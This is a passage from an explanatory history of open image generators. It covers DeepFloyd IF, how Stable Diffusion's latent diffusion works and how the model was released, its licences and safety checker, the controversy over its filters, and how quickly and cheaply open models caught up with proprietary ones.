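| Base model, 64 pixels | 2 billion parameters | 0.4, 0.9 or 4.3 billion |
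| Upsampler to 256 pixels | 0.6 billion | 0.45 or 1.2 billion |
| Upsampler to 1,024 pixels | 0.4 billion | 0.7 billion, not released |
| Training pairs | About 860 million, more than half of them private | 1.2 billion, mostly from LAION-5B |
| Examples seen by the base model, counting repeats | 5.1 billion | 7.4 billion (largest version) |
| FID on COCO | 7.27 | 8.86, 8.06 and 6.66, from smallest to largest |

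DeepFloyd trained mainly on LAION-A, a set of a billion image-text pairs that the team selected from the English part of LAION-5B for aesthetic quality. Stability AI announced that the team had removed near-duplicates, watermarked images, and sexual or otherwise inappropriate images. The team also used a few internal datasets, so outsiders could not reproduce the training exactly.

IF's FID of 6.66 is slightly better than Imagen's, and the scores support the claim that outsiders had built a model of roughly Imagen's quality on everyday scenes. They don't establish that IF outperformed Imagen, as The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text to image model* reported, because a gap of 0.61 between separately reported scores means little and nobody outside Google could compare the two models' pictures side by side. DeepFloyd promised a research paper that would presumably have explained the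 test, but the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd*, which assesses how open the release was, records no paper and no training code.

All three base models use the same text encoder, but their FID scores improved by more than two points as the image network grew. DeepFloyd took this as a sign that larger image networks were worth building. This is consistent with Google's finding that enlarging the image network helped, though enlarging the text encoder helped more.

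IF could render legible text in images. Its demonstration prompt asks for a kangaroo in front of the Eiffel Tower with a sign that reads "very deep learning", close to the phrase that DALL-E 2 had garbled. In its announcement, Stability AI described clear lettering and correct positioning as still difficult for most generators, and credited T5 for IF's ability to do both. This fits Google's results, where lettering and positioning were among the categories in which Imagen beat DALL-E 2 by the widest margins.

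Google had withheld Imagen partly because of what LAION's data contained, and the publicly released IF had the same problem. Stability AI's *DeepFloyd LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which includes the model card, warns that IF "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so strongly that viewers should be careful whatever the prompt. Its list of forbidden uses comes from DALL-E mini's model card by way of Stable Diffusion's. In the sample code, the user loads the safety checker and the watermark separately, so they are easy to leave out, although the licence forbids it.

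### What the paper gave away

Besides the design, Saharia and colleagues published the layer settings, learning rates and noise schedules for all three image networks. They also reported what had not worked, which can save others as much effort as knowing the design and settings. For example, averaging T5's embeddings into a single vector gave clearly worse pictures than letting the network attend to each word's embedding, and the training method that worked for the base model made the upsamplers worse. Anyone rebuilding Imagen could also use T5, which Google had released earlier, and LAION's public links to training images.

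That left the code, data cleaning and training. Wang wrote a rough version of the code in two days, though the volunteers needed longer to find its mistakes. Training was the main obstacle. DeepFloyd trained its middle-sized base model on 160 A100 processors for 3 million steps, and its largest base model has nearly five times as many parameters. Stability AI paid for the computing. DeepFloyd thanks Stability AI, LAION and Hugging Face in its acknowledgements but doesn't mention Wang, so his code may have played no direct part.

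Keeping the code private therefore delayed outsiders only briefly, but withholding the weights delayed them by most of a year. To train comparable weights, they also needed a sponsor with a large cluster. DeepFloyd may have spent some of that year on other work, since the earliest public trace of its project is a copy of T5 it uploaded in December 2022.

### Why Stable Diffusion had more influence

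Stable Diffusion became the model that most people ran, modified and built on, even though IF was better at rendering text and Google's judges had strongly preferred Imagen to the latent diffusion model they tested.

IF needed a lot of memory to run. The largest base model and the larger upsampler required a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory to reach 256 pixels, and 24 gigabytes to reach 1,024 with an upsampler borrowed from Stable Diffusion. DeepFloyd's own third stage would have raised this to 40 gigabytes. Moving parts of the model in and out of the card's memory lowered the requirement to 14 gigabytes but made the model slower, and fine-tuning still took about 28 gigabytes. Intel's OpenVINO toolkit offers a version for ordinary computers that uses the smallest base model by default, but it still requires a 27-gigabyte download and at least 32 gigabytes of working memory.

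Much of this burden comes from Imagen's use of T5, a pretrained language model, which reduced the computing needed for training. Google could run T5 over the training captions once and then unload it, but a home user types new prompts and has to load T5 each time the program starts. The rest comes from running diffusion on pixels, which takes much more computing than running it on a compressed version of the picture, as Stable Diffusion does.

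The licence was a bigger obstacle for businesses. It allowed only non-commercial research and applied the same limit to the model's output, so a designer could not sell a picture made with IF. Stability AI could revoke the licence at any time. Users also had to log in, accept the terms and share their contact details before downloading. Stability AI described these terms as temporary and promised a fully open version once it had gathered feedback. In June 2026 visitors to DeepFloyd's page still had to accept the licence, and the models dated from June 2023. The third stage was still missing, and a user had asked where it was on the page for DeepFloyd's *IF-I-L-v1.0*. Stability AI had meanwhile released Stable Diffusion XL under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that permits commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. A copy of the model, Weights' *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, still carries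 that licence.

Timing probably mattered most. Stable Diffusion had been public for eight months when IF arrived, and its users had already built tools for it. When Stability AI announced IF, it asked researchers whether three of these tools, DreamBooth, LoRA and ControlNet, could be made to work with IF at all. DreamBooth and LoRA teach a model a new face or style from a few pictures, and ControlNet lets a user fix the layout with a sketch or a pose. Karlo, Kakao Brain's copy of DALL-E 2, also came after Stable Diffusion and attracted few users, despite being smaller than IF and free for commercial use. Karlo produced worse images than IF, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a better licence alone would not have brought IF many users.

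IF still had users in June 2026, when Hugging Face counted about 16,800 recent downloads of its largest base model, although the public demo had been paused. By then, IF's ability to render text was no longer distinctive. Ideogram reported that in its own tests, its 9.3-billion-parameter Ideogram 4 rendered text better than open models with 20, 32 and 80 billion parameters.

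## Stable Diffusion: from a university paper to a public download

By the time the copies of DALL-E 2 and Imagen were ready, most people who wanted an open generator were using Stable Diffusion, which is not a copy of either. Its method, latent diffusion, comes from a university group in Germany that published it in December 2021, more than three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The group later took one idea from Google's Imagen paper and one trained model from OpenAI. A start-up, Stability AI, paid for the computing. On 22 August 2022, the weights went online for anyone to download.

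### From VQGAN to latent diffusion

The group had already built VQGAN, the image model that Crowson steered with CLIP and Dayma used in DALL-E mini. Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer described it in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), a few weeks before OpenAI announced DALL-E. Their system paired a tokenizer with a transformer, as DALL-E does, but they had a much smaller budget than OpenAI and generally trained on two to four graphics processors with a combined 48 gigabytes of memory.

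A year later the three and two colleagues published *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021), which replaced the transformer with a diffusion model and aimed to reduce the computing power needed to train and run such models. Training one of the strongest diffusion models of the time could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on the newer A100. German public funds supported the research, partly through a project on safe AI for automated driving.

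A diffusion model that works on pixels uses much of its computing on detail that nobody notices. Most of the information in a digital photograph describes tiny variations between neighbouring pixels, and the model has to process all of them at every step. Rombach and colleagues used a separate network to handle this detail by compressing the picture first. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, called the latent.

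VQGAN and DALL-E also compress pictures, but more severely. A transformer that generates one token at a time needs a short sequence, and in DALL-E mini the short sequence ruined faces. A diffusion model updates the whole grid at once, so it can work on a larger grid that preserves more of the picture.

### How latent diffusion works

The compressing network is an autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a picture $x$ into a latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$ whose height and width are smaller by a factor $f$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into a picture. Training the pair only to match pixel values would make the rebuilt pictures blurry, so Rombach and colleagues also compared the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and rebuilt pictures. For the same reason, they trained another network to tell real patches from rebuilt ones, so that the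 autoencoder could learn to make the two indistinguishable. A small penalty kept the numbers in the latent from spreading over a huge range.

Stable Diffusion's first version uses $f=8$ and stores four numbers at each position of the latent. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the saving is

$$\frac{512\times512\times3}{64\times64\times4}=\frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384}=48$$

The diffusion model thus has 48 times fewer values to clean up. Its denoising network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks the grid in stages to capture the overall composition and then enlarges it again to restore the detail. A copy of the project's code page on Hugging Face gives its size as 860 million parameters. It trains like any other diffusion model, except that the noisy latent $z_t$ takes the place of the noisy picture:

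$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Here $c$ is the caption and $\tau$ is the text encoder, which turns the caption into a list of vectors, one for each text token. The U-Net takes in these vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

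$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(c),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(c)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current features for the picture, the $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of each query vector. Every position in the grid supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and every text token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product $QK^T$ contains a score for each position and token pair. The softmax turns each position's scores into proportions that add up to one, and the position receives the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. If the prompt is "a red boat on a lake", the positions where a hull is forming can draw mainly on "red" and "boat", while those around it draw on "lake".

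To generate a picture, the program fills a 64 by 64 grid with random numbers and removes the noise in steps, using the same classifier-free guidance as GLIDE and Imagen. The decoder then produces the 512-pixel picture in one pass. Imagen's base model also works at 64 by 64, but it needs two more diffusion models to enlarge the result.

Cutting the number of values by a factor of 48 speeds up the program by a smaller factor. Rombach and colleagues measured the gain on the task of filling in missing parts of photographs. They compared a pixel model with latent models at $f=4$, where the latents have a sixteenth as many positions as the picture. All the models had the same number of parameters. The latent models trained about three times as fast, generated 512-pixel pictures nearly five times as fast, and had clearly better FID scores.

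The team tested how much compression is best by training six models, with $f$ from 1 (no compression) to 32, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. The models had the same number of parameters, and each trained for two million steps on a single A100. Those with little or no compression learned slowly, and the one with $f=32$ soon stopped improving because its autoencoder had discarded too much. By the end, the FID for $f=8$ was 38 points better than for $f=1$, the model trained directly on pixels. The small, fixed training budget favored the compressed models, so a company that can afford to train a pixel model for much longer may not need compression, as Google's results with Imagen suggest.

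For text-to-image generation, the group trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on LAION-400M. It scored an FID of 12.63 on COCO, compared with 12.24 for GLIDE, which has about four times as many parameters by the team's count. The researchers warned that such models make it easier to spread manipulated images and that deepfakes harm women disproportionately, but they still released their models. According to the English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the group, CompVis, put code and weights online the day after the paper appeared and updated them in April 2022.

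### What version 1 took from OpenAI and Google

The group trained the text encoder of its early 2022 latent diffusion model together with the U-Net. For Stable Diffusion, Rombach and Esser used a pretrained encoder and kept its weights frozen. They credit the idea to the Imagen paper in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, called the model a "Stable Diffusion Imagen variant" in an email to Amazon on 28 June 2022, five weeks after Google announced Imagen.

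Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network as its encoder instead of the much larger T5 that Google used. This saved memory but probably made the model worse at following complicated prompts, judging by Google's comparison of the two encoders. Rombach and Esser write in the model card that Stable Diffusion cannot produce legible text and has trouble with prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere".

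Despite these borrowings, Stable Diffusion is not a reimplementation of Imagen. Stability AI's technical expert told the court that the new model's structure came from the latent diffusion paper and CompVis's published code, and Getty did not dispute this. The group could also have built the model without CLIP as an encoder, as it had done with its previous model. Replacing CLIP's role in preparing the training data would have been harder, because LAION had used it to select the image-text pairs.

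### Training version 1

Rombach and Esser list the training stages in the model card. The model first trained for 237,000 steps at 256 by 256 pixels on the English part of LAION-5B, then for 194,000 steps at 512 by 512 on 170 million larger pictures, which produced version 1.1. Another 515,000 steps, on pictures that were probably free of watermarks and that a scoring program rated as attractive, produced version 1.2. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, that scoring program built on ratings from the model's early testers.

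Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continue training from version 1.2, with a tenth of the captions left blank to improve guidance. Version 1.4, which Stability AI recommended at the public release, trained for another 225,000 steps on a newer selection of attractive pictures. Its training totals 1,171,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 2.4 billion examples counting repeats. Imagen's base model trained on more than twice as many.

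The team used 256 A100 processors for a total of 150,000 processor-hours. That would take just over 24 days if every processor ran continuously, which fits Stability AI's statement in August that the training had taken place over the previous month. The usual cost estimate of $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour, covers only the computing, not the researchers' salaries or the years of work on VQGAN and latent diffusion.

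Unlike OpenAI with DALL-E 2, Rombach and Esser took no extra steps to remove duplicate images from the training data, and they report that their model memorised some of them. They also warn that the data contained adult material and that the model defaults to white and Western cultures.

### Who contributed what

Stability AI, a company registered in England, rented a large cluster of processors from Amazon. Mostaque agreed to let Rombach and another CompVis researcher use it, and CompVis thanks the company on its code page for a "generous compute donation". Several other groups supplied parts of the model.

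| Group | Contribution to version 1 |
|---|---|
| CompVis, Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich | Latent diffusion, its code, and the training, which Rombach led with Esser; publication of the weights |
| Runway, a start-up | Work by Esser, who had joined the company |
| Stability AI | Computing; some help with development; publicity; a hosted version |
| LAION | Links and captions for the training pictures |
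| OpenAI | CLIP's weights, for the text encoder and for LAION's selection of pictures |
| Google | The published idea of a frozen text encoder |
| Hugging Face | Hosting for the weights; help with the licence and safeguards |

The public soon came to see Stable Diffusion as Stability AI's product. Who had released version 1 became a legal question when Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the company over the use of its photographs. Getty argued that Stability AI had launched the model as its own, and cited emails from June and July 2022 in which Mostaque sought money for "our" image model.

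The High Court of Justice rejected this in November 2025. The files were on CompVis's pages, Stability AI's announcements only linked to them, and the licence named Rombach, Esser "and contributors" as the copyright owners. The judge thought collaborators would naturally write of "our" model. She had to rely almost entirely on documents, because hardly any witness could testify about the release. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists an appeal as pending.

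### The release in August 2022

Stability AI first tested Stable Diffusion on its own servers. By 10 August, more than 10,000 people were using it to make 1.7 million pictures a day. That day, the company announced that researchers could apply to download the weights. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand received access.

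The people preparing the launch had discussed what might go wrong. In a chat on 8 August, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face imagined someone removing the safeguards from the open model, generating "horrible things" and posting them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He thought the public would not distinguish the research model from the filtered service that Stability AI was about to sell under the same name. Passos suggested renaming the research model, but the model and the service kept the same name.

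The weights from the research preview soon leaked to 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfaked celebrities* page dates the incident to 17 August. A public release was already planned, so the leak brought general access forward by only a few days. But it suggests that a lab cannot expect a downloadable file given to a thousand people to stay among them. OpenAI's hosted preview of DALL-E 2 did not carry this risk.

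On 22 August CompVis published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its Hugging Face page, with the code on GitHub. A week later the blogger Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". The program needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought it notable mainly because people could run it at home on fairly cheap hardware.

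Stability AI opened its hosted version, DreamStudio, to the public at the same time. By mid-October, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, while the open version had about 200,000 downloads. Most people apparently preferred using a web page to installing software, even when the weights were free. But the download count understates the open version's reach, because one download can run a website that serves thousands of people.

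### The licence and the safety checker

In late July, according to a chat message from Mostaque, Rombach and Esser had wanted to use the Apache licence, which DALL-E Mega also has and which doesn't limit what people may generate. They eventually released the weights under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on, or builds a service with it, to pass on the restrictions. Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that ethical and legal use of the model was "your responsibility".

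CompVis advised more caution than its licence required. It called the weights "research artifacts" and recommended against using them in products without further safety measures. Unlike this advice, a licence gives the copyright owners grounds to act against a company that openly breaks the terms, but it does little to stop a person from breaking them at home, since the owners have no way to find out.

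The other safeguard was a safety checker, a program that examines each finished picture and blocks those it classes as unsuitable. It came with the standard software and was on by default, but it ran on the user's computer. Stability AI wrote that users could easily adjust its settings, and ActuIA, a French trade publication, noted that they could turn it off. The checker is useful to people who don't want to see sexual pictures by accident and to websites that choose to keep it, but unlike the filters on OpenAI's servers, it cannot stop anyone who wants such pictures.

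### The dispute over version 1.5

Stability AI planned further versions, but it did not control who released the next one. Around 20 October 2022, Runway released the weights for *stable-diffusion-v1-5* on Hugging Face under the same licence. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove them. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property, and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

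Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that version 1.5 continued the research of Esser and Rombach, and he thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model", implying that donating computing time did not make Stability AI the model's owner. Stability AI withdrew its request soon afterwards.

Some people in the discussion thought Runway had broken an understanding with its partner, and others thought Stability AI was holding the model back because politicians had complained about the first release. Neither company confirmed either explanation there. One commenter pointed out that the licence of the earlier versions irrevocably allows anyone to modify and redistribute them, so a model built on them would be hard to recall. Stability AI later accepted Runway's role, stating in a 2024 submission to the US government that CompVis had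 released version 1.0, Runway had released version 1.5, and Stability AI had taken over exclusive development in late 2022.

OpenAI could withhold DALL-E 2 on its own, but any of Stable Diffusion's several developers who had the weights could publish them, even if the others objected.

### Version 2.0 and the users who objected

Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022. Rombach, who had by then joined the company as head of research, led the work. The team trained the model from scratch and replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. It also used LAION's detector to remove pictures that looked sexual, with a strict cutoff that excluded any picture scoring above 0.1 for being unsafe.

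Fortune (2022) reported that it had become harder to make sexual pictures and pictures of celebrities. Users also found that adding the illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt no longer produced a popular fantasy style. Many assumed the company had removed artists' work from the training data, but Mostaque denied this and said the change came from how the software encoded text. Willison's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* (2022) gives the same explanation. OpenAI's CLIP had evidently learned a strong link between Rutkowski's name and a certain look, and OpenCLIP had not. The people who built version 1 could not have checked why, because OpenAI never published CLIP's training data.

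The removal of sexual pictures was deliberate and drew the angriest response. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quoted a moderator of a group devoted to such pictures, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque answered that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model trained on both sexual pictures and pictures of children. The operator of a hosted service can train a model on both and refuse prompts that combine them, but the developer of an open model cannot refuse prompts, so it has to decide before release what the model should be able to draw.

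Mostaque also told critics that they could train the sexual material back in. That made the filter weaker than it looked. Laionide's volunteers had found the same weakness when they taught the small GLIDE to draw people. Users who disliked version 2.0 could also avoid retraining by using version 1.4 or 1.5, which were still available.

Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company said that the data for version 2.0 had improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. It did not list people among these improvements, but the sample picture for version 2.1 was a portrait of a woman.

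| Version | Date | Released by | Text encoder | Filter for sexual training pictures | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | CompVis | OpenAI's CLIP | None described | Yes |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | OpenAI's CLIP | None described | Yes |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Stability AI | OpenCLIP | Strict | Yes |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | Stability AI | OpenCLIP | Looser | Yes |
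| XL 1.0 | July 2023 | Stability AI | Both | Not stated | Yes |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Stability AI | Not stated | Not stated | No |

### Anna Eshoo's letter and the case for openness

A month after the public release, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and to Alondra Nelson at the White House science office, asking the White House to act against the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a critical reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, dates her appeal to 22 September.

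Vote Smart, which archives politicians' statements, has the full text. Eshoo contrasted the model with DALL-E 2, which blocked many of the violent, sexual and deceptive pictures that Stable Diffusion could make. She cited reports of abuse from the first weeks and argued that nobody could know its full extent because people ran the model privately. She compared such models to nuclear information, which can serve peaceful or terrible ends, and urged the government to consider export controls on the models.

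Her point about the extent of abuse is hard to answer, since nobody keeps a central record of an open model's prompts. Some of her other claims are weaker. She wrote that Stability AI took no discernible steps against misuse before the release, but she also described the licence and the safety checker, and her real complaint was that users could get around them. She accused Mostaque of giving directions for misuse because he had told testers to make offensive pictures on their own processors once the model was out. He may have meant mainly to keep such pictures off the company's servers, but he clearly expected people to make them. Export controls would have come too late for version 1, which people around the world had already downloaded from a German university's page.

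Eshoo suspected that Stability AI had released the model to attract investors. The emails in the Getty case partly support this, since Mostaque was using the coming release to ask for money in June and July. They don't establish that he would have kept the model closed otherwise. Eshoo praised the company's aim of widening access to AI but objected to how it had pursued that aim.

At the launch, Stability AI justified openness by its creative benefit to users and spoke of "democratizing image generation". It made a fuller argument later, when governments were considering rules for open models. In *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, the company's 2023 letter to the US Senate, Mostaque wrote that the public must be able to scrutinise technology the economy will depend on, and that open models would foster competition and help the United States stay ahead.

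The company's 2024 submission, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, adds practical reasons. Researchers can examine an open model for faults and correct them by fine-tuning, small firms can build products without paying for training, and hospitals or banks can use a model without sending private data to another company. The submission also concedes much of Eshoo's point about control, acknowledging that the developers of an open model may see little of what others do with it. Stability AI answered that the businesses and websites that put models to use should share the responsibility, but this does not cover a person who runs the model alone.

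The argument from transparency fits version 1 well but Stability AI's later models less well. The developers of version 1 named the training data and listed every stage of training, so outsiders could look for the sources of its faults. The High Court of Justice noted that the model cards for Stable Diffusion XL no longer record how the company trained the model. Stability AI did not publish the weights for version 1.6, and customers could use it only through the company's servers.

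## How long the labs' lead lasted and what rebuilding cost

The length of the labs' lead depends on what outsiders had to achieve and which test their model had to pass. Stable Diffusion went online 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and 91 days after Google announced Imagen, but it copied neither model and was worse than Imagen at following prompts. DeepFloyd IF, which did follow Imagen's design and had a similar FID score, came out 340 days after Imagen was announced.

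### Four milestones

The lag between a lab's announcement and the outsiders' answer can end at any of four milestones:

1. Public code: an outsider posts a program that follows the lab's design.
2. Trained weights: anyone can download a trained model of that design, however weak.
3. Comparable quality: anyone can download a model, built by whatever method, that matches the lab's on a stated test.
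4. Home use: someone with a gaming graphics card can run a model of roughly that quality.

| Milestone | DALL-E (5 January 2021) | DALL-E 2 (6 April 2022) | Imagen (23 May 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Weeks (DALLE-pytorch) | 1 day (DALLE2-pytorch) | 2 days (imagen-pytorch) |
| Trained weights | Under 5 months (CogView, Chinese prompts); about 7 months (DALL-E mini, English prompts) | 96 days (LAION's decoder alone); 239 days (Karlo) | 340 days (DeepFloyd IF) |
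| Comparable quality | Under 5 months (CogView) or about 15 months (latent diffusion) | 138 days (Stable Diffusion 1.4) or 245 days (version 2.1) | 340 days (DeepFloyd IF) |
| Home use | 594 days at most (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 138 days (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 91 days (Stable Diffusion 1.4, weaker at following prompts); 340 days (DeepFloyd IF, on a 16-gigabyte card) |

The 138 days run from the announcement of DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 to 22 August 2022. Google announced Imagen 47 days after DALL-E 2, 91 days before the end of that period. DeepFloyd IF came out on 28 April 2023, 25 days less than a year after Imagen.

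Phil Wang wrote code for open versions of DALL-E 2 and Imagen almost immediately, but the programs were untrained. Writing the code marks the start of an effort to copy a model more than the end of a lab's lead.

Open trained weights took longest to appear for Imagen, although its method was simpler than DALL-E 2's, so difficulty alone cannot explain the delay. LAION's volunteers were already busy with DALL-E 2 when the Imagen paper appeared, and there is no public record of DeepFloyd's project before December 2022. More than half of the 340-day wait may therefore have passed before anyone with a large cluster started work.

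The 138 days between OpenAI's announcement of DALL-E 2 and the release of Stable Diffusion mostly measure how close two separate lines of research already were, not how long copying took. Rombach's group had published latent diffusion, with code and weights, in December 2021, and LAION had announced LAION-5B six days before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The method and the data would still have been available if OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 secret.

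The labs also had their models for some time before announcing them. Outside researchers were testing DALL-E 2 for OpenAI in February 2022, so its real lead over Stable Diffusion was about six months, even on the most generous assessment of Stable Diffusion's capabilities.

### The choice of test

CogView matched DALL-E on FID within five months, though only for Chinese prompts. Latent diffusion, whose text-to-image weights were public by April 2022, is a safer candidate for an open model that matched DALL-E. Its FID was 12.63, while published figures for DALL-E range from about 18 to 28 (lower is better).

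The open models compare less favorably with DALL-E 2 on FID. Karlo's score was about four points worse. Even the smallest version of DeepFloyd IF scored better than DALL-E 2, but it came out 387 days after OpenAI's announcement.

In the 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues, however, human judges rated DALL-E 2's images more realistic than those of every rival, including Stable Diffusion. On that evidence, outsiders had not caught up when the study came out.

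DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about the same in a later test by the company Artificial Analysis. It shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, hides which model made which, and turns their choices into chess-style scores. In September 2026 its *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave DALL-E 2 a score of 542, Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 548 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 a score of 455, with a margin of error of about 11 to 13 points. At those scores, judges should prefer DALL-E 2 to version 1.5 about 62% of the time, but should choose DALL-E 2 and version 2.1 about equally often. Version 2.1 came out on 7 December 2022, so by this test the lag was 245 days. The ranking doesn't include version 1.4.

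Open models took longest to catch up with the labs on prompt following. The first version of Stable Diffusion was weak at lettering and positioning, where Imagen excelled. DeepFloyd IF was the open model that caught up on lettering.

Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 after 138 days, after 245 days, or not by 2023, depending on the test. The 138-day figure is based on what users could do with the model, because the August release had not beaten DALL-E 2 in a head-to-head comparison. Realism is probably the most relevant test for someone worried about convincing fakes, and it gives one of the longer results.

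### The falling cost of training

The computing for the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000. MosaicML, a start-up that sold training software, estimated in January 2023 that training Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch would cost less than $160,000, and in April it reported that it had done so for less than $50,000. Part of the saving came from computing the text embeddings and compressed images in advance. Google had also computed text embeddings in advance for Imagen.

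Researchers then looked for designs that needed less computing to train. In *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), Vikash Sehwag and colleagues estimated that PixArt-α, the best earlier low-cost method, cost $28,400 to train. That would pay for 37.6 days on one machine with eight H100 processors, the generation after the A100. Their own model trained on such a machine in 2.6 days, for $1,890.

Most of that saving came from training the model's large main network on only a quarter of each picture. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed picture into patches and processes them together, so its work grows with the number of patches. Discarding 75% of the patches outright would leave the network too little information to learn well. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a small network, the patch mixer, which combines information from all the patches before any are discarded, so the remaining quarter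 contains some information about the rest.

The resulting model has 1.16 billion parameters and an FID of 12.7 on COCO. That score is close to those of the 2022 latent diffusion model and the full GLIDE model, which OpenAI had withheld less than three years earlier. It is about two points worse than DALL-E 2's. FID does not measure how well an image matches its prompt, so the comparison may overstate the cheap model's quality.

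| Model | Year | Computing cost | What its developers took from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E mini | 2021 | About $200 | VQGAN, BART, and CLIP for ranking |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 2022 | About $600,000 | CLIP's text network; LAION's data, which CLIP had selected |
| MosaicML's Stable Diffusion 2 | 2023 | Under $50,000 | Stable Diffusion's design and autoencoder; OpenCLIP; LAION's data |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | $28,400 | T5; Stable Diffusion's autoencoder; captions written by another AI model |
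| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 2024 | $1,890 | A finished autoencoder and text encoder; pictures made by earlier generators |

The training cost fell 317-fold, from $600,000 for Stable Diffusion to $1,890 for the later run. Both bills work out at close to $4 per processor-hour, so the saving came from using fewer hours, about 500 instead of 150,000. The later run's H100s each do perhaps two or three times as much work in an hour as Stable Diffusion's A100s, so the amount of computing fell by nearer a hundredfold.

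DALL-E mini shows that a cheap model was possible from the start, if users accepted smeared faces. The price of a reasonably good model fell after 2022. The bills do not include earlier experiments or salaries.

These costs also exclude the borrowed parts. A group starting from nothing would have had to train a text encoder and an autoencoder and collect captioned pictures. In January 2021, T5 was available, but little else was. Some later projects also borrowed more directly, by training on pictures made by earlier generators. Sehwag and colleagues trained on 37 million images and found that including synthetic ones significantly improved the results. Their cheap model therefore relied partly on the output of models that had cost far more to train.

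All this applies to matching a fixed and rather old standard. The cost of matching the current leading model has not clearly fallen, and the builders of leading models use much larger machines. Black Forest Labs, founded in 2024 by Robin Rombach and other developers of Stable Diffusion, trained the small open model it released in October 2026 on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are racks of 72 linked processors.

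### Catching up with GPT-4o

By 2025 the leading companies were now selling the public access to their image generators but kept the weights private. OpenAI added a new generator to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2025, and in April let other companies use it in their software under the name GPT Image 1. It was much better than its predecessors at lettering and at following long instructions. OpenAI had published papers on DALL-E and DALL-E 2 with designs that outsiders could copy, but it published no such paper for the new generator.

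Open models with similar aims still appeared. ByteDance's BAGEL and Salesforce's BLIP3-o, both released in May 2025, combined image understanding and generation, as GPT-4o did. By the loosest milestone, the release of any trained weights, the lag was two months. Matching OpenAI's image quality took longer. Artificial Analysis gives GPT Image 1 an Elo score of 1010. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, scored 888, which means judges should prefer OpenAI's model about two times in three. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 followed in September with a score of 944. In November, Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX.2 [dev], which scores 1000. That ten-point gap is within the margin of error and corresponds to a 51% win rate for OpenAI's model.

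Open models took eight months to catch up with GPT-4o's image generator on a lenient reading, or fifteen on a strict one. The longer figure runs to June 2026, when Ideogram released Ideogram 4.0, whose slower, higher-quality setting scored 1011.

Although the method was secret, this lag was not much longer than the one for Imagen, whose design Google had explained in detail. One reason may be that most of the useful advances were public by then, so any well-funded group could use them. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026), which describes how the start-up Krea trained its own open model, credits recent progress partly to transformer designs that scale well and to better captions and text encoders.

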